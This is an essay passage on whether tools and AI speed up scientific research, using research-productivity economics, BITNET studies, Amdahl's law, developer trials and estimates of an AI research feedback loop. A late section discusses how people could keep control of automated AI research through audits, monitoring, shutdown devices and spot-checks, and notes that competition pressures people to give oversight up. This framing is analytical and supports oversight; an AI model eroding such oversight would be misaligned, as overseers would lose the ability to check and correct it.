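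The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described how tools that build better tools could run away. Suppose AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They can then make the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on. The total time never exceeds 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years, however many doublings there are.

Human toolmakers do not run on the computers they improve. In the earlier example, suppose that better tools shorten each five-year round by 10%. If this went on forever, all future rounds would fit into the next 50 years. But if people need at least a year to build a new tool, learn to use it and find its faults, the rounds would stop getting shorter after about 40 years. Ability would then grow at a steady 10% a year, doubling about every seven years, which would still be extraordinarily fast.

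The one-year minimum is invented, but some minimum seems unavoidable as long as people take part. Hanson's thousands of small insights come from people who use a tool for real work and discover its faults, and new procedures spread only as fast as people can learn them. AI can shorten some of these stages, though how much it already speeds up AI research has to be measured. Machines would have minimum times too. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the rounds range from seconds, for an AI that rewrites the software around it, to decades, for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips.

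## Scientific progress: what past tools and networks did to its speed

Tools could speed up science a great deal without causing a runaway. In 1930 scientists had slide rules and printed journals, and by 2000 they had computers, email, online databases and the Web. If such tools make science much faster, there should be some sign of it in the record since 1930. It isn't obvious what to look for, but economists who study research have an equation that helps.

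### The idea production function

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review the ways of fitting this equation to data. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995. With R for research effort and A for accumulated knowledge, it is

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of knowledge, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ measures the returns to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is less than 1, the rate less than doubles, perhaps because some researchers duplicate one another's work.

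The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. With a fixed number of researchers, knowledge grows by the same percentage every year if β is 0, and by a shrinking percentage if β is positive.

The case in which λ and β are both 1 is easy to work through. The right side becomes θR/A, and multiplying both sides by A leaves

dA/dt = θR

A given amount of effort then adds a fixed amount of knowledge each year, however much people already know. Suppose effort grows by 4% a year and knowledge has settled into the same growth rate when a new tool makes every researcher twice as effective overnight. This has the same result as doubling R, and effort keeps growing by 4% a year from its new level.

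Knowledge grows by 8% a year at first, because researchers are adding twice as much to the same stock. But the stock soon becomes larger than it would have been without the tool, so the additions become a smaller percentage of it. After t years, the stock is 2 − e^(−0.04t) times what it would have been.

| Years after the doubling | Growth rate | Knowledge compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
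| 0 | 8.0% | 1.00 times |
| 10 | 6.0% | 1.33 times |
| 25 | 4.9% | 1.63 times |
| 50 | 4.3% | 1.86 times |
| 100 | 4.0% | 1.98 times |

A century later, researchers are still twice as effective as they would have been, and people know almost twice as much, but the growth rate has returned to its original level. To keep knowledge growing by 8% a year, effort would also have to keep growing by 8% a year, which would take a steady stream of new tools or new researchers.

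A single invention, even a great one, should therefore make knowledge grow faster for a time and leave a lasting gain in its level. If the growth rate did not rise permanently after the Internet arrived, that would not show that the Internet had no effect.

### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, working paper 2017, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure these quantities. It measures research productivity as the growth rate of some useful quantity divided by the effort devoted to improving it. Research productivity would stay constant if a fixed number of researchers could sustain steady exponential growth, as many economic models assume.

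Computer chips are their main example. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, or grown by about 35% a year. To measure effort, the economists added up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since chips improved at about the same rate throughout, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

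"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research output for the whole US economy by the growth of total factor productivity, which is the part of economic growth that additional labor and capital do not explain. Research effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth slowed somewhat. Productivity growth per unit of research effort therefore fell by a factor of 41. At that rate it halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growth steady.

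They found falls almost everywhere they looked, though the rates differ a great deal:

| Area | Period | Change in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% |
| Breast cancer, per published clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −10.1% |
| All cancers, per publication | 1975–2006 | −0.6% |
| Cotton yields, more favorable measure | 1969–2009 | +1.3% |

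Research productivity for cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before falling. Each published cancer trial saved more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006.

Research productivity for chips has one of the faster declines in the table, even though chips have improved the most. Bloom and colleagues explain this by estimating β, the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the growth rate of the thing being improved. β is 7/35, or 0.2, for chips and about 3.4 for the economy, where total factor productivity has grown by only about 1.5% a year. Each doubling of chip density makes the next one only slightly harder, but research productivity fell quickly because firms added so many researchers and went through so many doublings.

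These values strongly affect how much a tool can achieve. In the long run, doubling effort multiplies A by 2^(λ/β). If λ is 1, a tool that doubled the effectiveness of every chip researcher would eventually make chips 32 times as dense as they would otherwise be. The same doubling across the economy would raise total factor productivity by about 23%.

They also give a rough threshold for runaway growth. If each 1% rise in A produces tools that make researchers x% more effective, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λx − β), so it keeps rising only if λx is greater than β. For the economy, each 1% gain in productivity would have to make researchers more than 3.4% more effective. For chips the figure is only 0.2%, but because density grows by 35% a year, chip researchers would still need to become at least 7% more effective every year.

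Even those gains would have to add to what tools have already contributed. Bloom and colleagues count a laboratory's spending on computers as part of its research effort. Anything the computers contribute beyond their cost appears as higher research productivity, so the measured decline already accounts for the help from tools.

### Is the decline real?

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief comment on the working paper, questioned the use of percentages as the benchmark. A chip researcher in 2014 helped add vastly more transistors than one in 1971. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number on a chip by about three million, so even after dividing by 18, each researcher's yearly contribution had grown more than 150,000-fold.

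Bloom's team largely concede this, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They use percentages because people usually think of steady progress in living standards as steady percentage growth. Choosing percentages over absolute gains matters enormously for chips but less for the economy as a whole. Productivity in the 2000s was roughly three times its 1930s level but grew a little over half as fast, so the absolute yearly gain was less than twice as large. Research effort rose 23-fold, so research productivity fell more than tenfold in absolute terms too.

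A more serious difficulty is deciding whose effort to count. Chip research productivity fell by a factor of 8 on the strictest industry-wide measure and by a factor of 26 on the broadest. Counting only Intel's research gives a factor of 347, mostly because Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow measures of a new field often grow faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base.

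Narrow measures can also miss help from other fields. In 2020 the chess program Stockfish suddenly became much more efficient when its developers introduced neural networks. Anyone who counted only chess programmers would have credited them with a gain that depended on years of research elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues reply that such help would raise measured research productivity, so it can't explain a fall. That is right as long as the help hasn't been shrinking.

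Researcher quality may also have changed. If laboratories hire the best people first, the twentieth researcher adds less than the first, and headcount overstates the growth in research effort. Bloom's team tried to allow for this by using spending and wages, since less able researchers should earn less. Erdil and colleagues cite an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that this adjustment may not be enough. Crowding could have a similar effect. When Bloom's team set λ to 0.75 instead of 1 to allow for crowding, the decline slowed to 4.1% a year for the economy and 5.1% for chips.

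Output is also hard to measure. Economists can't observe total factor productivity directly, so they infer it from a model, and their estimates can differ widely. One estimate for China from 1978 to 2004 has it growing by 3.6% a year, while another data set puts its growth near zero. US figures are less controversial, but they reflect how well the economy allocates workers and capital as well as what its researchers discover. The measure of research effort for the US economy is also rather loose, since it includes spending on music, books and movies.

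Erdil and colleagues warn that, for many data sets, no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. The data are often too poor to separate λ from β or to identify the right measure of effort, so this result doesn't show that research is useless.

These objections don't make it likely that research productivity has been constant, because effort has grown much more than almost any plausible measure of progress. But they make the exact rate of decline uncertain, which makes it harder to estimate how much tools have offset the decline.

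### What an early network did for scientists

Economists have looked more directly for the effect of one network, BITNET, by using the dates when universities joined it. BITNET was an early academic network that let researchers exchange email and files. The City University of New York and Yale were its first members, in May 1981. Other universities joined over the next decade, so researchers can compare those that already had the network with those that had not yet joined.

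*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006; final version 2008) studied 270 American universities and 16,495 papers in seven leading electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991. It examined whether researchers from each possible pair of universities were more likely to write a paper together once both universities had BITNET.

Collaboration rose by about 40% on average, after allowing for changes in research spending, the number of doctorates awarded and other factors. Such papers were rare to begin with, as only about one pair in 750 published together in these journals in a typical year.

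The timing supports the idea that BITNET increased collaboration between universities. Collaboration between two universities did not rise until both had joined, even if one had joined earlier. It began to increase the following year and rose substantially in the second and third. However, universities did not join at random, and Agrawal and Goldfarb acknowledge that they could not fully rule out other explanations.

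Most of the benefit went to universities in the middle of the rankings. Collaboration between top-tier and middle-tier universities rose by 133%, and middle-tier universities published more papers overall, while top-tier universities did not. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network made it easier for universities to divide up a project, with one running expensive equipment and another analyzing the data.

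The increase was greatest for universities close to each other, such as MIT and Northeastern in the Boston area. Colleagues who can also meet may have more reason to write to each other, even though a network saves more time for people who live far apart.

This study can't show that BITNET made engineering progress faster. The seven journals published about as many papers as before, so when one university got more of the space, others got less. Agrawal and Goldfarb say they do not know whether overall productivity rose.

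In *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009) traced the individual careers of 3,771 life scientists at 430 American institutions, which avoided the problem of a fixed number of journals. They recorded when each institution adopted BITNET and when it got an Internet domain name.

| Scientists | Change in papers per year with BITNET | Change with a domain name |
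|---|---|---|
| All | Not significant | Not significant |
| Women | +13% | +9% |
| At universities ranked in the top 25 | Not significant | Not significant |
| At universities ranked 26–50 | +17% | +15% |
| At universities outside the top 50 | +6% | Not significant |

Scientists who had earned their doctorates 9 to 14 years earlier also published about 16% more, while those near the end of their careers gained nothing. Ding's team had expected women to benefit more than men because women often found it harder to move or travel for work. The network may have let them work with colleagues they otherwise could not have.

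Scientists at the top 25 universities did not publish more papers, but their papers appeared in journals with about 11% more citations. The network may therefore have helped them too, in a way that a count of papers would not show.

The average effect is less clear than the effects on particular groups. *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, the version published in 2010, covers a smaller sample of 3,114 scientists and reports that BITNET did raise productivity. The average evidently depends on which scientists are in the sample or how the researchers analyze them. Two of the economists' university, UMSL, summarized their research as showing that academics would have been less productive without early networks, but the 2009 results support that only for some academics.

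More papers per scientist may not mean more science, because a co-authored paper counts once for each author. Suppose two biologists each write two papers a year alone. If email lets them collaborate on all four, each is credited with four, but the total hasn't changed. Scientists at middle-ranked universities gained 13% more new co-authors when BITNET arrived, so some of their 17% increase in papers may have come from sharing credit. Ding and colleagues cite a study showing that collaboration grew at leading American universities, where the average number of authors per paper rose from 2.77 in 1981 to 4.24 in 1999.

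Patents provide better evidence that BITNET led to new work. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that inventors connected to universities patented substantially more after those universities joined the network. The increase came from new teams of inventors and from patents closely related to science. Patents with little connection to science did not increase, and neither did patents by corporate inventors with no university ties. If a general boom in invention had caused the increase, those other patents should have risen too.

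Like BITNET, easier access to certain genetically engineered mice brought more people into the research. DuPont had restricted research with the mice until agreements with the US National Institutes of Health removed many of the restrictions. A study that Ding's team describe found that citations to the original mouse papers then grew faster at institutions that had not worked with the mice before than at those that had. It is harder to tell from these citations whether the field as a whole moved faster.

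### Two readings of the record

The aggregate figures are consistent with two accounts of the Internet's effect on science. It may have made little difference to the pace of science, with research productivity falling as it would have anyway. Or it may have helped a great deal, but ideas were getting harder to find so quickly that research productivity still fell.

Both accounts can explain the same decline in research productivity. Productivity would fall by about 5% a year if ideas became 5% harder to find and tools contributed nothing, or if ideas became 8% harder to find and tools made researchers about 3% more effective. Bloom and colleagues measure only the net decline, so a better estimate of it would not show which account is right.

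The timing of the decline somewhat supports the more favorable account. Research productivity in the US economy fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s. It fell by a factor of nearly 5 before the 1980s but only 1.7 after, and it rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, as computers and networks were spreading.

This is suggestive, but productivity growth was unusually slow between 1973 and 1996, which makes the 1980s a low starting point. The later recovery may also owe more to shops and offices using computers than to scientists using them, and total factor productivity doesn't measure the two effects separately.

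The BITNET studies allow a rough check on the size of the effect. Ding's largest estimate for any group is a 17% increase in papers. Even if every researcher in the country became 17% more effective, and none of the increase came from researchers sharing credit for the same papers, the gain would offset only about three years of decline in research productivity, which has been falling by about 5% a year. It would also equal less than four years of the ordinary growth in research effort, which averaged 4.3% a year. An effect of that size could be valuable but too small to see in a graph that covers eighty years.

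BITNET offered only email and file transfer, however. Search engines, online journals and shared databases came later and may have helped much more. A set of tools that doubled researchers' effectiveness would have offset about 13 years of decline. John Van Reenen, one of Bloom's co-authors, is fairly hopeful. ZME Science reports that he counts easier communication among the sources of future ideas, along with population growth and globalization.

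The more favorable account is probably right in a weak form. Networks helped some scientists do work they would not otherwise have done, and there is little reason to think they slowed anyone else down by as much. But the measured gains are too small, and too concentrated among people who had been poorly connected, to support the claim that the Internet kept science from a much steeper slowdown. There is also no sign, up to 2015, of a loop in which each improvement in researchers' tools leads to a larger one.

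Part of the reason may be that access was not the main obstacle. The economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors had been getting their first patents at later ages and working in larger teams, which supports Chollet's claim about longer training and narrower specialization. A faster network does not shorten that training. Bloom and colleagues also mention causes unrelated to the difficulty of ideas, such as firms doing research mainly to protect their market position, which a better search engine would not change.

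To distinguish the two accounts, researchers would need to estimate what the tools contributed without relying on the net decline. They could compare fields that adopted a tool at different times, measuring something of lasting value in each, such as crop yields or years of life saved, instead of papers. If the tool mattered, progress in each field should speed up for a while after adoption and then slow again, leaving early adopters ahead until the others caught up. Otherwise, adoption dates should make no difference. AI tools have spread unevenly through the sciences since 2023, so the same comparison may be possible for them.

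Such comparisons tend to miss part of the benefit because discoveries spread. A chemist without a network connection can still read what connected chemists found, so late adopters speed up a little too. An experiment could partly avoid this by giving a tool to randomly chosen laboratories and comparing how long laboratories with and without it take to solve the same problems. If researchers included problems that earlier scientists had solved with the tools of their day, they could also begin to estimate how much of the decline comes from the problems themselves.

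## Augmented scientists and automated researchers compared

Premise 4 is that the gains from tools would be large and fast enough to produce a singularity, or at least to match what AI does for science. BITNET increased the output of the scientists it helped most by about 17%. That looks small by either standard, but small gains add up when millions of people share them, as Nick Bostrom once calculated.

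### One percent of ten million

Bostrom (2008), in *Three Ways to Advance Science*, imagined a cheap and completely safe drug that improves all-round cognitive performance by 1%. Nobody would notice the difference in one person. But Bostrom estimated that the world had 10 million scientists, and if they all took the drug, science would speed up about as much as if there were 100,000 more scientists.

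He concluded that even Einstein or Darwin at their peak could not have contributed as much in a year as the drug's inventor would. Better memory and concentration help in every field, including those, such as genetics, where relativity is of little use.

Bostrom had drugs and infant nutrition in mind, but the arithmetic applies to any source of the gain. *Smart Policy* counts the Web and email among the most powerful cognitive enhancements so far. By the same arithmetic, a tool that made every scientist 10% more effective would be worth a million extra scientists.

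The estimate assumes that thinking 1% better produces 1% more science. That probably overstates the gain for an astronomer who spends most of the year waiting for telescope time, and may understate it for a mathematician who is close to finding a proof. A gain equivalent to a hundred thousand scientists is also smaller than it sounds, because research effort in the United States has grown by an average of 4.3% a year, or about 1% every three months. A permanent 1% gain in researchers' effectiveness would eventually raise total factor productivity by only about 0.3%, based on Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the US economy.

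Tools can obviously do better than 1%. How much better depends on how much of a scientist's work they speed up.

### The work a tool leaves alone

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and a tool makes a share f of the work s times faster. The rest, 1 − f, takes as long as before. The new total is (1 − f) + f/s, so the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors can speed up a program. If a tool makes 60% of a scientist's work ten times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, a speed-up of 2.17 times. Even if the tool did its 60% instantly, the other 40% would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5 times.

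| Share of the work that the tool speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 100 |

If a tool already does 60% of the work at ten times human speed, making it even faster would add little. Having it do 90% of the work at the same speed would more than double the overall speed-up.

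The tool does not speed up the time people spend instructing it and checking its work. If the scientist in the example needs 10 extra hours of checking on a project that originally took 100 hours, the project takes 56 hours instead of 46, and the speed-up falls from 2.17 to 1.79.

A supporter of augmentation can reply that f keeps rising as AI assistants learn to do more kinds of work, but when f reaches 100%, the scientist no longer does any of the research.

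### What an automated researcher adds

The 40 hours that the tool does not speed up may include both work that still needs the scientist and time spent waiting for experiments. Suppose each takes 20 hours, and that an automated researcher could also do the scientist's work at ten times human speed.

| Part of the project | No AI | Augmented scientist | Automated researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can already do | 60 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
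| Work that still needs the scientist | 20 hours | 20 hours | 2 hours |
| Waiting for experiments | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Total | 100 hours | 46 hours | 28 hours |

On one project, the automated researcher is only about 1.6 times as fast as the augmented scientist. They differ more in how many projects can go on at once. If the AI needs no attention while it works, a scientist who works 2,000 hours a year could take part in at most 100 such projects a year, instead of 25. Automated researchers don't have this limit, because anyone with enough computing power can run more copies.

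Computing power is growing much faster than the number of scientists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Research effort in the United States grows 4.3% a year, doubling about every 16 years. Most AI chips will not be used for research, but the share that is can also rise, and a new copy of a model doesn't need twenty years of education.

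The copies would still need laboratories and equipment. Suppose there were a thousand times as many researchers but no more laboratories. If researchers and laboratories can partly replace each other, so that output is proportional to the square root of each, research would speed up by about 32 times. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of both and the laboratories are already full, research would not speed up.

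AI researchers run most of their experiments in data centers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. They also report that an attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power was inconclusive. So nobody knows whether AI research is closer to the first case or the second.

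In many kinds of biology, the wait for experiments would probably limit both automated researchers and augmented scientists, since cells take as long to grow for an AI as for a person. Automated researchers could gain the largest lead over augmented scientists in mathematics, which involves almost no waiting for equipment.

### Programmers as a test case

Most of the good evidence on skilled people working with AI comes from programming, which leaves detailed records and is also a large part of AI research. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided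 whether the developer could use AI.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%.

The tools in that trial are now old. METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February (METR, 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new developers. Both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small slowdown.

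METR calls these results very weak evidence of how much AI helps, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. The experiment therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), put the overall speed-up at 6%, with estimates for different tasks and developers ranging from 5% to 25%.

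People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the question.

The two can differ because people do more of a task when it takes less time. Suppose a researcher spends 24 hours a week on data analysis and 16 on deciding what to analyze and what the results mean. AI then makes the analysis ten times faster, and the researcher keeps the same hours. Without AI, the same week's work would take 256 hours (240 for analysis and 16 for thinking), or 6.4 times as long. But most of the extra analyses may be ones nobody would have bothered to do by hand, and the researcher still has only 16 hours to think about them.

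Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's staff, who knew how badly people had misjudged the effect in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also reviewed seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

### More code than people could review

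The best evidence of a large gain comes from a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double its engineers' output within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers.

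The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of the rise might have happened anyway, so He's team compared each developer with colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate was a gain of 1.46 times. The gain was about 12% when a developer began using AI and grew over the following months.

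The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request became larger. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because two stricter methods gave much smaller estimates, one of them not statistically significant. The company was also close to an ideal case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. In its older code, the gain was only about 12% and could have been due to chance.

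Reviewing did not speed up in the same way. The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

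Amdahl's law predicts a queue like this. When writing code becomes fast, progress is limited by the work people still have to do, which here was reading the code. The company mostly dealt with the queue by letting AI read the code too. Reversals of accepted changes did not become more common, so there is no sign of a sudden fall in quality, though He and colleagues warn that their measures could miss slower damage.

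A scientific field could respond to a flood of AI-assisted papers in the same way. Its members would still be called augmented scientists, but nobody would have read many of the papers or the objections to them.

### Scientists and teams

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026, *Nature*) examined about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics, apparently because scientists moved toward questions with plenty of data.

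The threefold difference is not the effect of AI, because ambitious scientists with well-funded laboratories are probably more likely to take up new methods and would have published more anyway. Much of the data also predates chatbots, so the "AI" is often an older machine-learning method for analyzing data. But the narrower focus is a reason for caution about Bostrom's arithmetic. If a tool makes every scientist more productive but leads them all to the same questions, they will duplicate more of one another's work, and science will gain less than the number of papers suggests.

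*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people augmented with AI to people alone and AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The combination tended to outperform the stronger partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. Combinations also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

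Those experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, and today's systems are far more capable, so the averages are out of date. But adding a person tended to make the result worse in tasks where the AI was better than the person, and that pattern may still hold. If it does, the number of such tasks will grow as AI improves.

### What happened in chess

Vinge proposed human–computer chess teams as a way "to get something even better" than a strong program. Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played such a match in 1998, each using a computer. In 2005, an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their method of working with the machines, which he thought had mattered more than skill at chess.

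Vinge had hoped for this, but it did not last. Programs became so strong that a person who overruled one was usually wrong.

A simple model shows how that can happen without the person getting any worse. Suppose a program finds the right move in 90% of difficult positions. Its human partner corrects half of its mistakes but also overrules 2% of its good moves. The corrections add 5 percentage points and the bad decisions subtract 1.8, so the team is right 93.2% of the time. Now suppose the program improves to 99%. The same person corrects half of the remaining mistakes, which adds only 0.5 points, and still overrules 2% of the good moves, which subtracts about 2. The team is now right 97.5% of the time, less often than the program alone.

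The person could avoid this by intervening less often, and would then do no harm but also contribute very little.

Research differs from chess in ways that favor people. Winning at chess is clearly defined, and a program can test itself by playing millions of games. Scientists have to decide which questions are worth asking, and they may not learn for years whether they chose well. But chess does show that a successful human–machine team can be a temporary stage, as the 2005 victory was a poor guide to who would be useful ten years later.

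### AI that does the research

Much of what is known about AI doing research comes from the companies that sell it. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of how well Claude and human researchers chose the next step in an AI research project. Models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. If this holds up, AI is improving at a kind of judgment that people often expect it to match last. But the decisions were about AI research at Anthropic, and the company was assessing its own product.

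In company tests, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but they fail most of the harder debugging problems. A model can measure each attempt to improve a program and keep whatever works, but when debugging, it has to find out what is wrong before it has anything to improve.

The results of academic studies are also mixed. In one study cited by Cunningham's team, reviewers rated AI research ideas highly compared with those from human experts. Another study followed four attempts to have AI carry out a research project by itself and found problems with its judgment and execution. These findings are compatible because a good-sounding idea is much easier to produce than a good result.

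OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure is also self-reported, and it measures computing use rather than discoveries. But OpenAI could have used that computing power for other work, including experiments, so it presumably thought the models were worth running.

### How strong the loop is so far

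Cunningham and colleagues combined such figures to estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in the number of researchers or chips. Three quantities have to multiply to more than 1:

- **The return to research.** AI algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so they set this at 1.
- **The response of research to better AI.** This is how much research effort effectively rises when AI models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
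- **The response of AI to better algorithms.** They estimate this at 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about 4.5 points.

The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they started from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released that month. In a survey about Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

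On these numbers, the loop is roughly equivalent to a k of 0.6, so a first gain would grow to about two and a half times its size before leveling off. Cunningham's team think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, which some answers in METR's survey suggest, would come to only about 4% a point. The team call the calculation very rough and expect the figure to rise as models improve.

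The fourfold gain is an estimate for augmented researchers, because it describes people working with AI. Amdahl's law suggests that people would be four times as fast if AI did 75% of the work instantly, ten times as fast if it did 90%, and a hundred times as fast if it did 99%. Automating the last few hours of human work would therefore add more speed than automating all the earlier ones, and a feedback loop that looks weak while people do a quarter of the work could become strong soon after they stop.

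Automated research could also stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that depends on two kinds of algorithm, only one of which AI is good at improving. If the computing times of the two add together, the one that AI can't improve soon accounts for nearly all of the total, and progress slows after a spurt. Amdahl's law thus applies to automated researchers too. Some algorithms are also near their limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

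Forecasts differ accordingly. In 2025, METR asked experts and skilled amateur forecasters about the chance that growth in effective computing power, a measure that includes better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median forecaster 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028.

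### Can people stay in control?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI will leave people behind. They argue that human power has always come mainly from technology rather than the brain. People today have much the same brains as people in the Stone Age, but better technology gives them far more control over their surroundings. On this view, one should compare AI with people who have AI, not with unaided people.

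They also expect AI to spread slowly, since organizations have to change how they work before they can benefit from it. More and more human work would then consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. A person would not have to approve every step, because people could control AI as they control other powerful machines, with audits, monitoring, limits on what it can reach and devices that shut it down when something goes wrong.

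So far, the economy looks more like their picture than like a runaway. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) tracks 12 signs that AI is transforming the economy as a whole. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. However, AI could speed up AI research well before it changes the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think this order is more likely, because AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check.

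Those who expect people to become the bottleneck can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's historical point that technology made humans powerful. But every earlier tool needed a person to do the thinking, so it could never make the person the slow part of the thinking. An engineer digs faster with an excavator than with a shovel, but still has to decide where to dig. A tool that also thinks may be held up by the person using it.

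METR (2026) thought that by late 2027, even staying informed about new models would be hard without good help from AI. So it had three of its staff spend two hours pretending to have AI systems that could do tasks of about 200 hours, to find out how they would work with them.

Much depends on how many hours people must spend to keep control of the research. If a scientist has to spend 20 hours on every project, a thousandfold increase in projects would need a thousand times as many scientists. If the scientist checks one project in a hundred and relies on automated monitoring for the rest, ten times as many would be enough. But people would then give up understanding most of the research, and they would have to trust that the unchecked projects were like the checked ones.

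Competition makes it tempting to give up human control for speed. Vinge argued that the advantages of automation are so compelling that anyone who forbids an advance merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. The company that He and colleagues studied let human review shrink even without pressure from rivals, because the reviewers had too much to read. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that law and professional standards can require supervision, as they do in medicine and aviation. Such rules could keep people in control, but they would slow the work.

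### When an assistant stops being a tool

Vinge thought that a machine far more intelligent than us, like the one Good described, would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. An AI assistant could stop being a tool for thinking long before it was that intelligent, one task at a time, and without anyone losing control of it.

A person can control research without contributing to it. The head of a foundation may decide that a laboratory should work on malaria, and may end its funding if the work goes badly, without contributing any ideas. Someone who gives an automated researcher a goal and can switch it off is similarly in charge, but the system has not made them a better scientist.

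As in the hidden-phone example, the test is whether the whole system does better than its best part working alone. If the AI would have done just as well without the scientist, it is an automated researcher that the scientist merely owns. The answer may differ between tasks in the same project. A chemist might add nothing to the data analysis but be the only one to notice that a surprising result came from a dirty flask.

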